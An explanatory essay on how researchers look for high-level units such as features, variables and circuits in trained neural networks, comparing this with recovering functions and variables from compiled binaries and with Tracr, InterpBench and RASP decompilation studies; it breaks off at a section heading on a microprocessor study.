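# Finding high-level units inside trained neural networks that nobody designed

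## What a high-level unit is, and why training does not supply one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. Such networks translate text, recognise faces and run chatbots. Their developers can read every number inside them and still be unable to say which part does what. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, and much of their research is a search for high-level units. These are parts of a network that are larger or more abstract than its basic elements and that carry identifiable information or do an identifiable job.

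The basic elements of a neural network are simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* (2002) describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, with many units that correspond to neurons and weights that measure the strength of the connections between them. Researchers now usually call these elements neurons, so "unit" can refer to something larger. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the network computes each layer's values from those of the previous layer. For each neuron, it multiplies every incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with incoming values 2 and 5, weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1 has the sum 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, so its value after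 ReLU is 0. For a whole layer, the formula is f(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming values, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function.

The values that a network computes for one input are its activations. The activations of two neurons define a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. Those of a layer of 4,000 neurons define a point in a space with 4,000 axes, which obeys the same geometry. A direction in this activation space is a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations. Several directions together span a subspace, which a researcher can read or remove as a whole.

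Training sets a network's weights and biases, which start at random values. The developer feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and runs backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often many millions of times. A self-organised network is one whose internal arrangement came from a process like this, or from selection, without a designer's plan.

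A functional decomposition divides a system into semi-independent parts, each with a role that one can describe without referring to its inner details. For example, "the gearbox changes the ratio between engine speed and wheel speed" is true of many gearboxes with different cogs. A high-level unit may hold information, like a variable in a program, or do a job, like a subroutine. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers the information-holding kind more basic. Someone can, with difficulty, understand a program written as one giant function, but has little hope of understanding it if its memory does not break down into variables with coherent meanings.

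Olah also explains why a decomposition is needed. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values. A network that takes only 100 yes-or-no values has about 10^30 possible inputs, too many to describe its behaviour by listing the output for each. The weights are a finite description of the same behaviour, like the code of a compiled program, but they help only once a reader knows what the quantities they connect stand for.

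### Why designed systems come with units

People who build a radio or a payroll system divide the work before they begin. For a radio, one group makes the power supply and another makes the tuner. They agree on what will pass between the two parts, so neither group needs to know the details of the other's work. This process also produces names, drawings and boundaries that a repairer can use decades later.

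Herbert Simon described this arrangement in general terms in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Employees in the same department, for instance, generally deal with each other more than with employees in other departments. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour over long ones.

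Simon's worked case is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers in the table of rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks stays below some small number ε. Suppose the two cubicles of one room start at 10 and 30 degrees, and those of an equal room next door at 20 and 40. After some hours the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 30. Days later both are near 25. Once the temperature within each room has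 evened out, the room is a high-level unit in an exact sense, because a single thermometer reading per room is enough to describe what happens next.

Simon thought that such structure could arise without a designer. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and face a one per cent chance of interruption each time they add a part. Tempus builds the whole watch in one go, and his unfinished work falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and then joins those. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every watch, but nine attempts in ten succeed and a failure loses only the unfinished assembly, whereas Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million. By Simon's estimate, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex forms that evolve from simple ones should therefore mostly be hierarchies of stable parts,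 because other forms would have taken too long to appear.

That argument applies poorly to neural networks. The watchmaker's handicap comes from interruptions that destroy incomplete work, whereas each training step keeps its small improvement, however thinly it is spread over the weights. Simon's second example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to training. Opening the safe blind takes about fifty billion billion trials, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The error signal in training is a little like a click for every weight, but the best value of one weight depends on nearly all the others, while the correct setting of each dial is independent of the rest. The argument therefore does not show that training will produce separable parts, although nothing rules them out and selection sometimes does produce them.

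There are also doubts about whether near decomposability holds in general. *Simon on complexity*, a 2013 essay on the 1962 paper, objects that small differences can have large effects in nonlinear systems, so it is hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. Neural networks are nonlinear by construction. Lecture notes on *The Architecture of Complexity* repeat a question about the evidence, which is whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic to them because they fail to understand the parts that are not. The same question arises when someone finds a few tidy parts in a network and leaves the rest undescribed.

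### Why training need not do the same

Training measures the error of the output, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score, even if one handles different tasks in separate parts and the other mixes them thoroughly. A developer can add a penalty that favours separation, but ordinary training has no such penalty and no rule that a neuron should serve a single purpose. If a neuron that helps with one task can also lower the error on another, training will push the weights toward using it for both.

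A further reason is mathematical, and it holds even for perfect training. Many internal arrangements compute exactly the same function. Take a layer of two neurons that hold two variables, a tens digit and a units digit, with one neuron for each. For the number 31 the activations are (3, 1). Now turn the activation space clockwise by 45 degrees. The new activations are

- first neuron: (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83
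- second neuron: (1 − 3)/√2 ≈ −1.41

Neither neuron now holds a digit. The first carries the sum of the digits and the second their difference, both rescaled. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly. It used to read the tens digit with the weights (1, 0), and it now needs the weights (0.71, −0.71), which give 0.71 × 2.83 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 3. The weights (0.71, 0.71) recover the units digit, 1. In general, if R is the rotation, replacing the incoming weights W₁ with RW₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because R⁻¹R is the identity. Any other invertible transformation works too. All the networks in this infinite family have the same training score, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer the one in which each digit has its own neuron.

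The freedom shrinks once an activation function comes between the two layers. ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It leaves (3, 1) as it is, but it turns (2.83, −1.41) into (2.83, 0). If the next layer then undoes the rotation, it gets (2, 2), so the number 31 has become 22. Swapping two neurons, or doubling a neuron's value and halving its outgoing weights, still leaves the output unchanged, but a rotation by 45 degrees generally changes it. The architecture therefore makes the axes of single neurons special, and Olah calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. He reports that layers with activation functions often do line up their features with single neurons, and compares this with the way programmers tend to store one thing per byte on a processor that handles bytes. Parts of a network with only linear steps do not favor single neurons in this way.

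Even where this encouragement exists, it often fails. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that many in the field hold the hypothesis that networks represent features "in superposition", with each feature spread across several neurons and the features' directions almost at right angles to each other. Superposition allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, but the features overlap somewhat.

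The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are present together, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The scheme's average error therefore grows with how often the features occur together. A space with thousands of axes has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and each interferes only slightly with any other.

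Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". The word usually means a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the plural in a sentence, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Olah finds this definition too tied to what humans can name. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the things that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. He rejects the looser definition of a feature as any function of the input, because "car or cat", which looks like an arbitrary mixture, would then count equally with "car". Williams and colleagues add that "feature" can mean either the internal state that represents something (which philosophers call the vehicle) or the external property it represents (the content). A researcher can know that a network represents plurals without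 knowing which internal state represents them.

The difficulty of interpreting single neurons is weak evidence that a network has no units, because a unit can lie along a direction that spans many neurons. In the rotated example, the tens digit is still there, as exact as before, but along a slanting direction instead of in a single neuron. Olah makes the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Embeddings may have one direction for singular and plural, another for male and female, and another for large and small. None of these lies on an axis, but one could rotate the space until each had its own.

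### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network

Philosophers argued over this inference long before networks became large. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, took beliefs as their candidate units. In everyday psychology, they wrote, a belief is a separate state with a meaning. It can arise or vanish alone, and it is active in some episodes and idle in others. In their example, Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. He believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed for the season, and that the train the butler claims to have taken no longer runs. Either belief could have led him to the conclusion, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did.

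They then built a network for which, in their view, there is no such fact. Network A had 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons (those between input and output) and one output neuron. Each input was a string of 16 binary digits, eight for an animal and eight for a property, so that "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true propositions, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "cats have fins". They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network judged all sixteen correctly, and in that sense stored them, but each judgment depended on many weights, biases and hidden neurons, and each weight affected the judgments of many propositions. For Network B, they added a seventeenth proposition, "fish have eggs", and trained again. The weights of the two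 networks differed in many places, and no single difference represented the new proposition.

They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then nothing in the head corresponds to a single belief, and beliefs may turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not claim that memory works this way.

One objection was that the propositions might have separate encodings that are merely hard to see. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence over a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not show such an encoding was impossible and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. They rejected the suggestion that the belief is the pattern of hidden activations,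 which for "dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12), because a pattern lasts only as long as its input and people keep their beliefs while they think about something else. They also rejected the suggestion that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the dispositions behind different patterns are inseparable in such a network.

In their own results, Network A also gave the right answer to "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. Sixteen separate records of the training propositions would not have helped with these, so the network must have used something more general, perhaps a likeness between cats and dogs. If it had high-level units, they may have corresponded to kinds of animal or groups of properties, and a search for one part per proposition would miss them.

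Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected the inference that if no separate structure stands for a proposition, the representation of that proposition has no causal role. The inference holds only if causes must be separate structures, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that they must be. Items that are distinct at one level of description need not be distinct at the level below. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia, for example, has a definite role in genetics, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample, and Egan describes it as one in which a single distributed representation can appear or disappear independently of the others. How far a network can have such separable behaviour and still count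 as fully distributed is open to dispute.

Egan's reply makes room for units at a higher level, but it does not find any. For that one needs to know which levels there are. The usual scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain it with a supermarket cash register:

| Marr's level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds. |
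| Algorithmic or representational | By what steps, and on what representation? | Decimal digits, from the right, with carrying |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Cogs or silicon |

Claims about language models fall into the same three levels. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "The model locates the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form" is an algorithmic claim. "These neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation. High-level units mostly belong to the algorithmic level. Each level also limits the others, because the task narrows which algorithms are plausible and the hardware narrows which are possible.

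Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. On this view, a division of a network is good if it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. The position is reasonable, but some divisions are still better than others, and anyone who proposes a unit must still predict what will happen when it changes.

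### Ablation, probing and activation patching

Three methods produce most of the evidence for and against proposed units. The pair of digits can illustrate all three. In this example, the activations are the rotated ones, (2.83, −1.41), and the next layer undoes the rotation and outputs ten times the tens digit plus the units digit, which is 31.

**Ablation** removes or silences a part to see what stops working. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the next layer recovers the digits (1, −1) and the output is 9. Both digits are wrong, so the neuron is not dedicated to either one. If the researcher instead removes the slanting direction that carries the tens digit, the digits become (0, 1) and the output is 1, as expected when only the tens digit is lost. Researchers often set a neuron to its average value instead of zero, because the neuron may never be zero in normal operation,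 and a network in an abnormal state can fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

Ablation can also miss a part that matters. The philosopher Andy Clark had proposed a similar test, as a thought experiment, for identifying the active belief in a distributed network. Under his test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, his belief about the hotel might have come to mind and led him to the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the train belief as the cause. The same problem arises in a network with a backup for some function, where removing either copy may have no visible effect.

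**Probing** leaves the network unchanged. The researcher records activations for many inputs whose properties are known, then trains a simple model called a probe, often just a weighted sum, to recover a property from the activations. In the example, a probe would learn the weights (0.71, −0.71) and recover the tens digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple model can use, but not that the network uses it. Other probes could recover the sum of the digits, or three times one digit minus twice the other, equally well from the same activations. Researchers keep probes simple because a complicated one might compute the property itself from information that the network never combines.

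**Activation patching** replaces part of a network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another. It is often called an interchange intervention when the researcher has used a hypothesis about the algorithm to predict beforehand how the output should change. For instance, we can run the example network on 31 and on 52, then copy only the value along the tens-digit direction from the second run into the first. If this direction holds the tens digit, the output should be 51, and it is. Patching disturbs the network less than ablation does because the replacement value comes from a real input, but the combination of old and new parts may still be one that no real input produces.

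Carrying over the first neuron instead gives an output of 47.5. If that neuron held the tens digit, the output would be 51. The result fits if the neuron holds the sum of the digits, because the output is 5.5 times the sum plus 4.5 times the difference (the tens digit minus the units digit). With the sum from 52 and the difference from 31, that makes 5.5 × 7 + 4.5 × 2 = 47.5. The division into digits and the division into sum and difference both pass every patching test in this linear network, because each describes it completely. A later nonlinear step that acted on the tens digit alone would be a reason to prefer the digits, since a description in sums and differences would have to recombine them before that step.

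## Recovering functions and variables from a compiled program

People who analyse software without its source code also have to work out what a large set of unlabelled numbers stands for. Companies usually sell programs as binaries, which contain instructions for the processor but not the text the programmers wrote. Analysts examine binaries to look for malware, security flaws or copied code. They have one advantage over people who study trained networks, because they know that a person wrote the program using functions and variables.

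A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine instructions. It leaves out names and comments because the processor can run the instructions without them. It also discards the division into source files and most types, which specify whether a value is, say, a whole number, a letter or a memory address. Developers can have the compiler store this information next to the instructions as debug symbols, but they usually strip the symbols from the version they release.

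Much else survives compilation. Manufacturers document what every instruction does, and compilers follow shared conventions so that separately compiled pieces of code can work together. On a Linux computer with a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, a function generally receives its first two arguments (the values it works on) in the registers rdi and rsi, and returns a whole number in rax. Registers are a small set of storage slots inside the processor, so a function that needs more room reserves a block of memory, called its stack frame. It finds each variable there by the variable's distance from an address in another register. Memory is divided into bytes, and most bytes belong to a single value.

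### From sixteen bytes to a named loop

The following 16 bytes, in hexadecimal notation, are a complete function:

`31 C0 31 C9 39 F1 7D 07 03 04 8F FF C1 EB F5 C3`

Analysis begins with disassembly, which translates bytes into instructions according to the processor manufacturer's manual. In the disassembled code, eax, ecx and esi are the lower halves of the registers rax, rcx and rsi.

| Position | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
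|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 C0 | xor eax, eax | Set eax to 0 |
| 2 | 31 C9 | xor ecx, ecx | Set ecx to 0 |
| 4 | 39 F1 | cmp ecx, esi | Compare ecx with esi |
| 6 | 7D 07 | jge 15 | If ecx is at least esi, go to 15 |
| 8 | 03 04 8F | add eax, [rdi+rcx*4] | Add the number at address rdi + 4 × rcx to eax |
| 11 | FF C1 | inc ecx | Add 1 to ecx |
| 13 | EB F5 | jmp 4 | Go back to 4 |
| 15 | C3 | ret | Return to the caller |

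These instructions vary in length, so disassembly has to start at the right byte. Starting at position 9 instead of 8 gives 04 8F, a valid instruction that adds 143 to the lowest byte of eax. Disassemblers can avoid such errors by starting at the program's entry point and following the jumps, but some programs keep data among their instructions or calculate jump targets only while they run.

The next step is to find where each function begins and ends. *XDA* (2020), a paper on disassembly by machine learning, defines the task as finding the addresses of each function's first byte and the first byte after its end. Functions are defined in source code, and little remains of them in machine code except jumps to an address and back. Many begin with a standard sequence of instructions that sets up the stack frame, but optimising compilers often omit it. The example function lacks this sequence.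 An analyst would find its start from the code that calls it and its end from the return instruction.

The analyst then traces the control flow, the order in which instructions can run. The jump at position 13 leads back to position 4, so the instructions in between form a loop. The comparison at the top determines when the loop stops.

To recover variables and types, the analyst looks at how the code uses each register:

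- rdi arrives as the first argument and serves only as an address, so it points to the start of an array. The factor of 4 means that each element takes up four bytes.
- esi arrives as the second argument and serves only as a limit, so it is the number of elements.
- ecx starts at 0 and rises by 1 on each pass, so it is the index.
- eax accumulates the elements, and by convention it carries the result back to the caller, so it is the total.

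With names added, the function looks like this in the programming language C:

```
int sum(int *numbers, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += numbers[i];
    return total;
}
```

Parts of this are guesswork. The instruction jge compares signed numbers, so the count can be negative. But the processor adds signed and unsigned numbers the same way, so an analyst can't tell from these bytes which kind the array held. The programmer may have written a different kind of loop, and may have called the total "balance". Analysts look for such details in the surrounding code. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey, describes tools that name variables by rule. If a program passes a variable to strcpy, a standard routine that copies text, such a tool can name the variable after its role as the source or destination.

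The division into an array, a count, an index and a total is much less open to doubt, and an analyst can test it by intervention, using the same reasoning as in activation patching. Suppose the function runs on the numbers 5, 7 and 9. After two passes, ecx should be 2 and eax should be 12. If the analyst pauses the program there and sets ecx back to 0, the loop should go through the whole array again and return 12 + 21 = 33.

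The last step groups functions into modules, such as the part of a program that compresses files. *Trim My View* (2025), a study of robot firmware, uses a method called BCD that treats each function as a point in a network. It connects two functions if one calls the other, if they refer to the same data, or if they are next to each other in memory, since compilers tend to place functions from the same module together. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups with many internal connections and few external ones. This works to the extent that the program is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. *BinXSight* (2026), a system that summarises binaries, also relies on this property, on the grounds that programmers try to write modules that each provide one complete feature and depend little on the others.

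### How optimisation breaks up the original units

Compilers can also rewrite code to make it faster or smaller. Developers set the level of optimisation, from O0 (almost none) to O3. The optimised program gives the same results, but its parts may no longer match those in the source.

After compilation, variables no longer have fixed places. According to *From Heuristics to Transformers* (2026), a survey of type recovery, the same register may hold an address at the beginning of a function and an ordinary number at the end. Conversely, one variable can appear at two different distances from the stack pointer, the register that marks the top of the stack. If the pointer moves by eight bytes partway through a function, a variable that was 16 bytes away is now 24 bytes away, and a tool may count it as two variables.

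A compiler can even spread one variable over several places. For the summing loop, it can use instructions that add four numbers at once and keep four partial sums. With the numbers 1 to 8, the partial sums come to 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the code adds them up to get 36 only after the loop ends. Until then, the total exists only as the sum of four slots, much as the tens digit in the rotated network existed only along a slanting direction.

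A function can disappear altogether through inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to the function with a copy of its body. Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*. In coreutils, a package of basic commands for tasks such as listing and copying files, the compiler inlined 1,183 of 2,070 functions at optimisation level O3, and 997 of these no longer existed as separate functions. Across all the binaries they tested, it inlined about 33 per cent of functions on average at each of the levels O1, O2 and O3. When they chose compiler settings that greatly increased inlining, the scores of two systems that predict a function's name from its code fell by 24 and 76 per cent.

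Inlining also disrupts the search for modules, because most methods rely on which function calls which. *What Makes the Best Decomposition?* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compiled 51 open-source projects with 17 compiler versions and six optimisation settings for four types of processor, producing 100,768 binaries. With the GCC compiler, the average binary had about 430 functions at O0 and 300 at O3. The study used debug symbols to identify the source functions in each binary function, then constructed a best possible division with boundaries at functions that the compiler had not inlined. Compared with this standard, existing methods either covered too little of the program or produced modules that changed from one compilation to the next. *N2NMatcher* (2026) builds on this by predicting which functions will remain as boundaries under different settings and dividing the binary there.

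In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) used open-source C and C++ programs to build a large test of how well language models recover variable names and types. They compiled each program twice, with and without debug symbols. From the version with symbols, they recorded the name and type that belonged to every byte of each stack frame. They ran the other version through a decompiler, which turns machine code into something like source code, and replaced the variable names in the output with placeholders such as VAR1. They then asked seven language models of 13 to 15 billion parameters to supply the variable names and types for 40,000 functions.

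The models did badly on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true answers that it finds. For variable names on 64-bit Intel-type processors, five of the seven models scored just over 0.1 at O0, and all seven scored around 0.05 at O1 to O3, even though synonyms counted as correct. Scores for types, which had to match exactly, were lower still. The study left out larger and commercial models, so it does not show the best that anyone could achieve in 2026. Names are also a harsh standard, since Won and colleagues cite earlier research in which two developers had only a 6.9 per cent chance of choosing the same name for the same function.

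Some of the difficulty arises before the code reaches any model. From the same collection of programs, the decompiler produced 5.92 million variables at optimisation level O0 but only 2.28 million at O1. It also fails to recognise groups of variables. In one example, the source code defines a structure, a single variable with three fields. Without debug symbols, the decompiler keeps all the bytes but splits them into three unrelated variables called local_1c, local_18 and local_14.

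### Olah's analogy, item by item

In the 2022 essay from which the idea of a privileged basis came, Olah compared the study of neural networks with this kind of work. He matched the parts as follows:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights and biases |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

An instruction in a binary, like a weight in a network, means little until a reader knows what the quantities it connects stand for, but the instruction is much more informative. In the summing loop, a reader could tell from jge that the comparison was signed, and from the factor of 4 how large each element was. A network repeats a few operations with billions of different numbers, so the type of operation gives almost no clue to its purpose.

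A network's architecture is as well documented as any processor, and it makes the work easier by fixing the order of operations in advance, so the analyst has no code to disassemble and no hidden loops to trace. The analyst of the summing loop, however, knew that eax held the result because all compilers for that system put it there, and there is no such convention in training.

A program's memory and a network's activations are both long lists of numbers. Programmers have a reason to give each variable its own place in memory, because separate values are easier to work with, but training doesn't favor this separation unless the activation function makes it do so. The problem goes away in special cases, such as the attention-only networks Olah mentions. A researcher can describe each operation in those networks in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, just as one can describe some functions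 by their arguments and return value alone.

The comparison of variables with features is the weakest part of the analogy. A compiler lets two variables share a register only when the program never needs both at once, so the register has only one meaning at a time. In superposition, features share neurons at the same moment. A deeper difference is that the reverse engineer knows variables existed, since someone declared them, and can compile other programs with debug symbols to measure how well a method recovers them. Someone studying a trained network knows the rules it runs on but can't be sure that it contains variables, and has no original source to check an answer against.

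### Networks compiled from a written program

One way to obtain a network with known units is to write a program and compile it into the network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each position in the text. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks of the kind described earlier, process each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to these lists, which researchers call the residual stream.

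The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. An elementwise operation transforms the value at each position, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. One of Tracr's examples, frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation produces the variable is_x, with the values 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the values up to and including each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

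Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
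6. It combines the blocks into ordinary weight tables.

The network for frac_prevs has 14 dimensions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Every variable therefore has a known location, as in a program compiled without optimisation.

Lindner and colleagues then tried a process similar to optimisation, training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the other weights fixed and penalised differences from the original network's output at each layer. For frac_prevs, six dimensions were enough for almost the same performance. With eight, the compressed network discarded the letters it did not need and gave x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly separate dimensions, while the position markers were represented in superposition.

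A program that sorts numbers turned out differently. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network represented each number's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed one apparently used the size of a single value. So although only the projection had changed, the written program no longer exactly described the network's units.

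Uncompressed Tracr networks have the opposite problem of looking nothing like trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. To get more realistic networks with known structure, they trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones part by part. In each training step, they made the same interchange intervention on a part of the compiled network and on the matching part of the new one, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced values in parts that had no match, and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, unmatched parts ended up performing some of the computation.

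InterpBench contains 86 transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the set of parts that do a task and the connections among them. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks, scoring each method by the chance that it would rank a true connection above a false one. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention and removes those that make little difference, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks, some with circuits that people had identified by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from an improved version of edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients. The basic version did poorly.

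These rankings may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because of the special training, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The "known" circuits are also open to doubt. Parts outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their values with those from other inputs or with their average, but some had an effect when set to zero. The circuits may not be entirely correct, or zero may be too unnatural a value to test with.

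Once the right parts have been found, researchers still need to work out what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the 163 parts of 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each part back to a variable in its RASP program. They then gave language models each circuit with some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each part, the models made observations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal with ablation or patching. The best model for each measure put 79 per cent of the parts in the right one of five categories and described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly. Always choosing the most common category would get 44 per cent of the parts right. Describing the parts in detail was harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger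 models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and most failures came from incomplete tests or code that did not run.

### From compiled networks to trained ones

A method that fails on a compiled network probably will not work on a language model, but success on a compiled network is much weaker evidence that it will. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A compiled network is certain to contain a readable program, written in terms that people find natural. InterpBench also fixes the size of the units in advance by assigning each variable to a whole attention head or MLP. The networks are tiny and perform one task each, so they have too few features to need superposition. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations. The transformer in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows such a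 test because each MLP's output is by design a sum of known vectors. A method that learned the MLP's whole mapping from input to output recovered these vectors better than a sparse autoencoder, which learned only from the output.

Selection is also a problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 RASP programs to InterpBench. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Such a benchmark keeps only the programs that suited the training procedure, and these may be easier to recover than what ordinary training produces.

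The best evidence that ordinary training can produce program-like units comes from attempts to extract programs from trained transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the usual way, with no program to imitate, and then rewrote each one as a program in a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact except that it simplifies the steps that rescale activations, but the resulting program can be enormous. They then removed every line they could while the program still gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For a network that finds the most common letter in a text, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each letter occurs and output the one with the highest count.

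Huang and colleagues' success at decompiling a network depended on how well it had learned its task. They trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle the longer inputs, and failed for the networks that could not. Among formal-language tasks, such as recognising correctly nested brackets, it worked for nine of the 14 on which a network could handle longer inputs and for none of the other three. The researchers think that the networks that failed on longer inputs rely on more entangled mechanisms for which no short program exists, although they accept that the method can also miss a program that does exist.

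Even when extraction succeeds, it does not always yield the same program for a task. For copying text in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from different networks. One builds a table of three-token sequences, and the other only looks up and copies earlier positions. A reverse engineer who found these programs in two binaries would conclude that two programmers had solved the problem differently, and training may likewise have produced two different solutions. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to express an entire language model, because the model's training data is so varied, but that a model may contain small programs for particular tasks.

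## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Compiled networks let researchers test a method on something they already understand. Neuroscientists have no brain they understand that well, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a computer chip instead. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari VCS games console. They recorded its activity and damaged it as neuroscientists do with brains, and asked whether the results would reveal the parts that engineers know it has.

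Those parts form a hierarchy. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and the instruction decoder turns it into signals that switch other circuits on or off. Registers hold one byte each. The arithmetic logic unit (ALU) combines bytes, for example by adding them. Its eight-bit adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

The wiring diagram came from an earlier project, Visual6502, whose members removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this diagram computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the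 games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick, so the study covers only what the games do as they start up.

### Patterns in the wiring and activity

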